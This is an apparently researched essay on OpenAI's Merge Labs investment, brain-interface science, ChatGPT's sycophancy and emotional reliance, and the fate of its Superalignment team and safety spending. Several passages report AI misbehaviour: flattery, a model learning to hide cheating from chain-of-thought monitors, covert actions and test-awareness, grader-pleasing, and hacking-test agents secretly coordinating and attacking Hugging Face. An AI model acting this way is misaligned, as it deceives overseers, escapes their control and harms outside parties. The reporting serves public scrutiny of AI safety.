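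Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* reported that the round valued the company at $850 million and that OpenAI invested the most. TechCrunch relied on one unnamed source for this, and Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* cites TechCrunch, so it isn't independent confirmation. The claim is probably true, since the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that much of the money would come from OpenAI's ventures team. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* noted that the exact amount OpenAI invested isn't publicly known.

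Whatever the amount, it was small for OpenAI. Even the whole $252 million would be about 0.03% of OpenAI's valuation later that year. In 2025 OpenAI had agreed to a deal worth about $6.5 billion, roughly 26 times as much, for io, a company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive to make AI gadgets. But a new laboratory can use only a limited amount of money. Built In's *Merge Labs* lists 32 employees, and Tom's Hardware ranks the company behind only Neuralink among the best-funded brain-interface efforts in the US.

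### Altman on both sides of the deal

Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, the company it invested in. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Merge Labs' co-founders also sit on its board, so he is a director of both companies. Merge Labs had no product, but if its $850 million valuation included the new money, the shares kept by the founders and other early holders were worth about $600 million on paper. Nobody has published how much of that belongs to Altman.

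In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI described Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". It did not mention whether its board had reviewed the deal or whether he had stayed out of the decision. In March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The board had also set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). The House committee wrote to Altman in May asking for the audit committee's records. Its letter deals mainly with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has a large stake, and does not mention Merge Labs.

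Altman's testimony in Musk's lawsuit gives some idea of how OpenAI handles these conflicts. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), he said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI signed an energy agreement with Helion in 2024. He also described a "standard corporate recusal" in a deal with Reddit, a company in which he held shares. The board was to approve the final terms, and he had "other people in the room" with him, although most people would understand recusal to mean that he left the room.

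Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion in total, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Merge Labs's absence from the list means little because the values were for 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced its investment. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the planned share listing to bring closer scrutiny of such deals. US rules require a company that is going public to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which its executives have a material interest, so OpenAI's prospectus should show what it paid and what Altman stood to gain.

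OpenAI may also have invested for reasons unrelated to merging. It has done business with its chief executive's companies in fusion power, anti-ageing drugs, payments and computer chips. Given those deals, it might well have invested in Altman's brain-interface start-up too, whatever its board thought about a merge.

### How would ultrasound read a brain?

Neurons communicate by electrical pulses. Neuralink records these with fine electrodes that a robot inserts a few millimetres into the brain. The signal is clean but comes only from neurons close to the electrodes, and scar tissue can weaken it over time.

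Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, but it picks up the neurons' activity indirectly:

1. A probe sends pulses of very high-pitched sound into the brain, and moving blood cells reflect a little of it.
2. Busy neurons need more oxygen, so more blood flows to them over the next few seconds.
3. A computer compares successive echoes and maps where the blood flow has changed.
4. Software trained on earlier recordings guesses from the map what the person is doing or intends to do.

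Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can distinguish details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of human cortex that size contains about thirty neurons, so the method cannot track individual neurons. It is also slow, because it infers neural activity from blood flow, which takes seconds to respond, while neurons fire in thousandths of a second.

Still, ultrasound works to some extent. In 2021 Norman, Shapiro and colleagues used it to predict whether a monkey was about to move left or right. The group later extended this to eight directions, in real time. Choosing among eight directions conveys 3 bits of information, so a device that did this perfectly every two seconds would send 1.5 bits a second, far slower than typing. In 2024 Claire Rabut, Norman, Shapiro and colleagues used ultrasound to record activity in one man's brain while he played a simple video game and strummed a guitar.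 He had lost part of his skull to an injury, and surgeons had replaced it with a plastic that lets ultrasound through.

Merge Labs hopes to get a faster and sharper signal with what Norman calls "molecular reporters". The company hasn't said which molecules it will use, but the most likely candidates come from Shapiro's laboratory. Some microbes float by building *gas vesicles*, tiny gas-filled protein shells that strongly reflect ultrasound. Shapiro's group transferred the genes for these shells into mammalian cells, then altered the shells so that their echo changes when calcium rises inside the cell. Calcium rises when a neuron fires, so ultrasound could detect firing directly in neurons that contain these shells, without waiting for blood flow to change.

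The group reported in 2023 that it had detected calcium signals this way in living animals, but the cells were responding to a drug. This result falls far short of reading an animal's intentions, let alone a person's.

The genes also have to reach the neurons. A harmless virus could carry them, and in 2018 Shapiro's laboratory used ultrasound to open the blood-brain barrier in mice so that viruses could deliver genes to chosen parts of the brain. Core Memory reported that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. Unlike a headset, the new genes would also be hard to remove.

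The first devices might require surgery, although news reports often call the approach non-invasive. The company promises only to "avoid implants into brain tissue". Bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound, so the first devices might sit beneath the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. The founders hope that later versions can go outside the head.

Ultrasound can influence neurons as well as read them. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it through volunteers' skulls at the part of the brain that handles touch, and the volunteers became slightly better at telling two nearby points on the skin apart. In 2022 researchers at the Salk Institute in California gave neurons in mice a gene that made them sensitive to ultrasound, then used ultrasound to move the animals' limbs. Both results are impressive, but they are only a small step towards putting a sentence into somebody's mind.

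Merge Labs published no timetable for clinical trials when it launched, and said it would "think in decades rather than years", according to TechInformed. A small device made by Forest was in an early safety trial in Britain. Merge Labs has since advertised for people to grow neurons in the laboratory and to manage the paperwork for animal studies, both jobs for a company in the early stages of research. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reported in October that a competitor, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

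Electrodes are well ahead for now. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with the paralysing disease ALS has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, to speak with that accuracy, and that he works full time. He had used it daily for two years without researchers present.

### Better controls, or peace between species?

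OpenAI gave a modest reason for the investment. It wrote that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that brain interfaces would let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". Touchscreens were also more direct than keyboards. The same reason would justify the purchase of io just as well, and nobody thinks that wearing a smart earbud makes a person and an AI one species.

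Altman's reason for a merge in 2017 was to prevent a conflict between humans and AI, a reason OpenAI did not mention. Blania came a little closer to it when he told Core Memory that a device of this kind was "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. That goal is more ambitious than better controls, but he was talking about imagination and creativity, not survival. The company's name does come from the Silicon Valley idea of the merge, but this is weak evidence of its aims, since the founders could have chosen the name because Altman had made it familiar.

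Someone who wanted an interface mainly to prevent conflict would probably want it to do things like help people notice when an AI is deceiving them. They would also want it before superintelligence arrived. Altman thought in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in a few thousand days, but Merge Labs is working on a timescale of decades.

One part of OpenAI's plan could blur the line between person and machine. OpenAI expects interfaces to need AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", and it will work with Merge Labs on AI models for the research. Suppose a woman thinks of telling her sister she can't come on Sunday. The signal is weak, so the AI fills in the rest, as a phone does when it completes a word, and sends a polite excuse about work. She might have given that excuse herself, or she might have told the truth. After a few years of this, neither she nor her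 sister could easily tell which of her messages were her own. This would be a kind of merge, but one in which the AI made more and more of the decisions.

### Would a faster connection be enough?

Musk argued for brain implants by saying that people output information too slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech researchers Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister replied that the fingers are not what makes people slow. They estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

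A very good typist manages about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it.

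Typists also slow down considerably when they copy random letters, although their fingers can move just as fast. Zheng and Meister concluded that thought itself is the bottleneck, and that a telephone would serve Musk as well as an implant. Neuralink's own results fit this fairly well. The company reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant gave a paralysed man most of the cursor control that other people get from a mouse. That is a wonderful result for him, but it supports Bostrom's doubts about implants for healthy people.

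AI has no such limit. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at 3 bits each, produces 300 bits a second. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second, a person would need thirty hours to take in one hour of that output. The 3 bits are a rough assumption, but even at 1 bit a token the model would be ten times as fast as a person, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. If the estimate for people is roughly right, it supports Bostrom's point that a wider channel into the brain is not enough.

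*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, argues that the estimate ignores most of what the brain does to control the body, such as the constant small corrections that keep a person upright. This is right about the brain, but few people want to communicate those corrections to an AI. The number itself is also open to question, because a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues put speech at about 39 bits a second. Zheng and Meister included that result in their own survey, where the figures ran from about 5 to 50, so "10" is best read as a rough average. At 50 bits a second, people would still be six times slower than the model in the example.

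The most important objection for a merge is that Zheng and Meister measured what people can do with their existing bodies. An architect may picture a house in far more detail than she can describe, and an interface that captured the picture would save her days of drawing. Zheng and Meister would answer that people overestimate how much detail such pictures contain. Nobody has built such an interface, so nobody knows who is right. The interface might also pick up things she was not trying to send, such as doubt or boredom, which could help an AI understand what she wanted but would be just as useful for manipulating her.

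Bandwidth is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to prevent a conflict. Two trading firms can exchange millions of messages a second and remain rivals. Control also needs very little bandwidth, since a president can call off a war with one word. The president has to understand the situation first, but a faster connection would help with that only if slow communication were the obstacle, and it probably isn't the obstacle for a person supervising a much cleverer AI.

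### Close friends with a chatbot

Altman's other kind of merge, close friendship with a chatbot, needs no new science. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a warm manner and could hold a spoken conversation, and many people grew fond of it. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Altman wrote that this pointed towards AI systems that "get to know you over your life". A chatbot that remembers past conversations is easier to confide in and harder to leave for a competitor.

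Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with nearly anything, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance liked it, and the company went ahead. OpenAI also said that memory might make the flattery worse in some cases.

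When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. After strong protests from users, some of whom described the loss as a bereavement, the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Altman wrote that the attachment felt "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology. He could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions, which he thought could be great but which made him uneasy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests and petitions. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size.

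### How common is emotional reliance?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this comes to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and a different definition of attachment could produce a very different number. The estimate might not include someone who consults ChatGPT before every decision but has no feelings about it, although that person has merged with it more thoroughly than someone who just enjoys its company.

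Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had deliberately given it features that make users dependent, including memory, a humanlike manner and constant agreement. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November, other families and users filed seven more suits, some over suicides and some over delusions that they said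 the chatbot had reinforced.

### A plan to merge, or a wish to keep customers?

The Raines had strong reason to assume the worst about OpenAI's motives, and they alleged a commercial one. They accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market to beat its competitors and of putting engagement before safety, but did not suggest that anyone was trying to merge their son with AI.

Other evidence favours the commercial explanation. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had released the flattering update after tests showed that it made people more likely to come back each day. The newspaper also said that in October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer new model was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. Daily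 users are a different measure, but the difference would not have reassured Altman in 2017, when he compared "attention hacking" to sugar. In January 2026 OpenAI decided to test advertising in ChatGPT, which gave it another reason to want people to return often.

If OpenAI had wanted a behavioural merge for its own sake, it would hardly have retired the model that people loved most, or trained GPT-5 to encourage users who preferred talking to a chatbot to spend time with other people. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests and defined good behaviour itself, but a company trying to deepen people's dependence would not have written that definition.

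Altman has not opposed such friendships altogether. The same month, he wrote that ChatGPT should "act like a friend" for adults who wanted it to, though not in order to maximise use. A belief in a merge could explain this, but so could a company's wish to address many complaints that the new version of its popular product was cold.

A behavioural merge can happen without anyone planning it. Altman wrote in 2017 that phones and social media had already started one. The companies behind them were mostly trying to sell advertisements. OpenAI could take the merge much further in the same way, by giving people what they like and checking whether they come back, even while Altman says the result makes him uneasy.

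## What happened to the Superalignment team and to OpenAI's spending on safety?

Altman's 2025 plan for superintelligence and any safe merge both depend on solving the alignment problem. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve it and promised the team a great deal of compute. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work say it never received most of the compute.

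### What did OpenAI promise?

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it might lead to human extinction, and that the company had no way of controlling it. Developers trained AI mainly by having people judge its answers, but people would not be able to judge the work of an AI much cleverer than they were. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the Superalignment team. Most of the existing alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

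They planned to build an AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align its more capable successors. To check this AI before trusting it, they wanted to use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether their tests caught them.

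This plan needed a lot of chips, so the compute pledge mattered at least as much as the new team. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount".

### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI much cleverer than themselves. They had no such AI to test, so they put a weak AI model in the place of the people and had it supervise a stronger one. The experiment went as follows:

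1. They trained a small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions. It got some of these wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called this score the ceiling.

A student that merely copied its teacher would score no better than the teacher. But a large model already knows a good deal from its earlier training, so a flawed teacher might be enough to show it what the task is. The researchers measured how far this happened with the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

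PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The gap is 20 points and the student has made up 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 would mean it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

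The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher. Changing the training to also reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher, raised the figure to nearly 80%. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40% with teachers close to their own size. Going in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped.

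The results were worst on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. OpenAI uses such predictions to train ChatGPT. On this task, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

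The real problem is probably harder than the experiment. A superhuman model will have been trained on a great deal of text by and about people, so it might easily predict what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes, and say that instead of the truth. GPT-4 had no comparable information about the small model's mistakes. It had also been trained on text in which people had already solved problems like the ones in the tests, but nobody has written down solutions to problems that only a superhuman AI can solve.

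Later work explained some of these results but did not remove the difficulty. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved limits on how well a student can do. These limits depend heavily on the teacher, which has to be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy. If the student trains for too long, it also learns the teacher's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had already observed. This dependence on the teacher is discouraging if the teachers are people, who cannot easily be made more accurate about things they do not understand.

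OpenAI's researchers became more interested in monitoring strong models than in teaching them. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, and their colleagues found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. When they penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. This method still uses a weak model to supervise a strong one, but with the more modest aim of catching bad behaviour. OpenAI relies on the same method in its proposal of November 2026, though its chief scientist expects it to work less well as models improve. With about seven months of the four years left, OpenAI has not claimed to have solved the problem.

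### How much compute did the team get?

A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The company's quarterly budgets gave the team far less, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

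Kahn's sources were all anonymous, which usually weakens a story like this, but they had good reason to be, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising it. Altman said he had not known about this and that the company was changing the paperwork. Leike made a complaint similar to that of Kahn's sources under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

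Five sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence in the company. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was neglecting its promise before there was any personal quarrel that could explain it.

According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the Superalignment team had received around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He did not deny the finding in that statement, and OpenAI does not seem to have published its own figure.

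### What did the 20% mean?

Strictly, OpenAI pledged the team only 20% of the compute it had already secured in July 2023, so the pledge may have been much smaller than it sounded. The Center for AI Safety described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a permanent share of all the company's compute. The South China Morning Post left out the pledge's words "to date", so its readers could easily have thought that it covered compute OpenAI had yet to acquire.

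OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The differences are large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Suppose it had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and tripled this every year, so that it had 900 units in July 2025. The pledge could then have meant any of the following:

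| Reading of the pledge | Compute for alignment in July 2025 | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 180 units | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 units | 2.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 units | 0.6% |
| 1–2% of the 2023 stock until the fourth year | 1–2 units | 0.1–0.2% |

Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

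The most natural reading is probably 20 units every year. OpenAI would have had 300 units by July 2024, so on that reading the team's share should not have fallen below about 7% in its first year, and 1–2% was far too little. The New Yorker's figure would just about fit a pledge of 5 units a year, which would have been 1.7% of the 300. But it is hard to believe anyone reading the announcement in 2023 would have understood it that way.

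OpenAI has a better defence: it pledged the compute to solving the problem, not to one team. Its announcement said it expected "many teams to contribute". On this view it still has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and growth has made that much easier. If its compute keeps tripling, 20 units will by then be about a quarter of one percent of the total. OpenAI may well have used that much on alignment already. If so, it is odd that it has not said so, since publishing the figure would rebut a very damaging story.

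A fixed amount was a strange thing to promise. As OpenAI gets more compute, its models become more capable and take more work to check, so a safety budget that stays the same while everything else triples will soon be inadequate.

### Who left, and why?

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike resigned within days and criticized the company. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded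 the company Safe Superintelligence.

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They stressed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the ones OpenAI was building. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the Superalignment team's main paper was a set of experiments on existing models.

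More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate is uncertain because he no longer worked there and the number depends on whose work one includes, but the author list of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows a similar decline. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu left that summer, after Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI had already dismissed Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner in April, reportedly for leaking information. (Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive.) At least seven of the twelve authors were therefore gone within nine months of the paper's publication.

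Kokotajlo thought the departures were a result of people "individually giving up", not a coordinated move. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

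In October 2024 Miles Brundage left too. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, and he wrote that neither was. He wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI split up his team.

By then OpenAI had a new team called Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced in September under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team too in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Mission Alignment had promoted the company's stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone, while Superalignment had worked on how to control a superintelligence. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, nonetheless treated the two closures as part of the same pattern.

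Altman explained the departures by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. His explanation is candid and seems at least partly true, though he presents a dispute about priorities and compute as a clash of temperaments.

In the most recent departures, which became public in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter to the company's safety committees, the three denied mishandling anything and wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI said there had been a "significant breach of trust", which it had investigated, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with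 raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence. The timing was bad for OpenAI either way. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had helped investigate the worst safety failure in the company's history. If safety staff now hesitate to talk to outside experts, OpenAI will lose useful advice, even if the dismissals were entirely justified.

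### Did OpenAI spread its safety work across other teams?

OpenAI argues that it moved its safety work rather than abandoning it. When it closed the Superalignment team, it said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this argument might have some merit, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

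There is a sensible argument for having safety researchers work alongside the people who train the models. A separate safety team can write excellent papers that those people never read. Researchers who work with them can change how a model is trained while there is still time, and they do not need a senior ally to get them compute. The Superalignment team did need one, and when Sutskever lost his influence, nobody else on the team was senior enough to argue for its compute.

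Some of the record supports OpenAI. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, agreed that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Baker and Gao's research on chains of thought came out ten months after OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI has also worked with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers. In 2025 they trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and cut the rate of such actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became better at noticing when it was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations later found that models can come to favour whatever the grader seems to want over what the user asked for,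 and that this increases as training goes on. OpenAI would not have helped to find this problem with its own methods if it cared only about appearances.

Outside reviewers give OpenAI moderate credit on safety. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment because it tests its models in more ways and works with a range of outside testers. Anthropic came first in the other five areas and overall. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it has no obvious reason to flatter either company.

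The failure in July 2026 is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's case. Roughly 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking ability, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Not For Private Gain*, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, set out how this happened in its September update (2026). One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' improvised message board in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

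OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which were among the best things its safety researchers had produced since 2024, but the company later acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The danger of spreading safety work across teams is that every team can use the tools, but no one has to make sure that they do. If the people who ran the hacking tests had answered to someone whose only job was to keep agents under control, that person might have asked in May why the agents were writing to each other.

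This deserves only limited weight, because the Superalignment team worked on future systems and might not have been watching either. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems after their developers accidentally left them unconfined, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious. The incident does show that good safety research somewhere in the company is not enough.

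### Does the safety committee fill the gap?

Shortly after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can require the company to hold back a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

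But the committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff, although the Foundation has hired several people to give away money. The members can read a report and ask for another week of tests, but they can't watch thousands of agents, so they depend on the company to tell them when something has gone wrong. Nobody has said publicly whether they knew about the message board before July. OpenAI's head of safety systems, who might have told them, announced his departure days before the attack.

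By September 2026, the Foundation had not named the second director who is supposed to sit only on its own board, though it had appointed two new directors to both boards. Each of the two runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

### How much money does OpenAI give to others?

OpenAI has published amounts for some of its grants. In December 2023, it and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. These sums are useful to university researchers, who often cannot afford to run large models, but they are tiny for OpenAI. If it supplied even a tenth of Merge Labs' $252 million in funding, it put more into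 that company than into these two efforts combined.

The Foundation promised far more at the restructuring in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harm AI might do. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or when it would spend it. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these and other causes. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion in September, so the Foundation could afford the $25 billion if OpenAI's valuation holds up.

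Even if it does, the money will not necessarily make OpenAI's own models safer. A vaccine stockpile, for example, might protect people from an engineered virus without helping anyone notice that a model's answers were deceptive. It also matters who decides how resources are used. The Superalignment team needed compute inside the company, which no outside grant could have bought, because only OpenAI's staff can run experiments on its unreleased models.

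### What can nobody measure from outside?

OpenAI does not publish how many people work on safety, what it spends on them or how much of its compute they use. The published staff numbers (25 for Superalignment, 7 for Mission Alignment and Kokotajlo's count, which fell from 30 to 16) cover particular groups at particular times, so readers cannot add them up or compare them with today's total.

It is also hard to say what counts as safety spending. Suppose a researcher spends a year teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. The model is now safer, because it is less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake, but it is also a better product. If her work counts, OpenAI spends a great deal on safety, as does every other AI company, but it might spend very little if only work with no commercial use counts. A company can honestly use either definition, and will tend to use the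 one that makes it look better.

Compute would be easier to report than staff. OpenAI allocates it every quarter, so it must know roughly how much each project receives. It could publish the share used for work such as testing whether models deceive people and finding ways to supervise models smarter than their supervisors. Competitors would learn little from one percentage, and outsiders could at least see whether the share was rising or falling.

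### Do the embedded assessors have employee-like access?

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". The idea is that outsiders who can only test a finished model will miss most of what matters, such as how the company trains it, who monitors it and what worries staff. Later that month, the research institute GovAI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published its own principles the next day and wanted time to fix any problems before assessors made them public.

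On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
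- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

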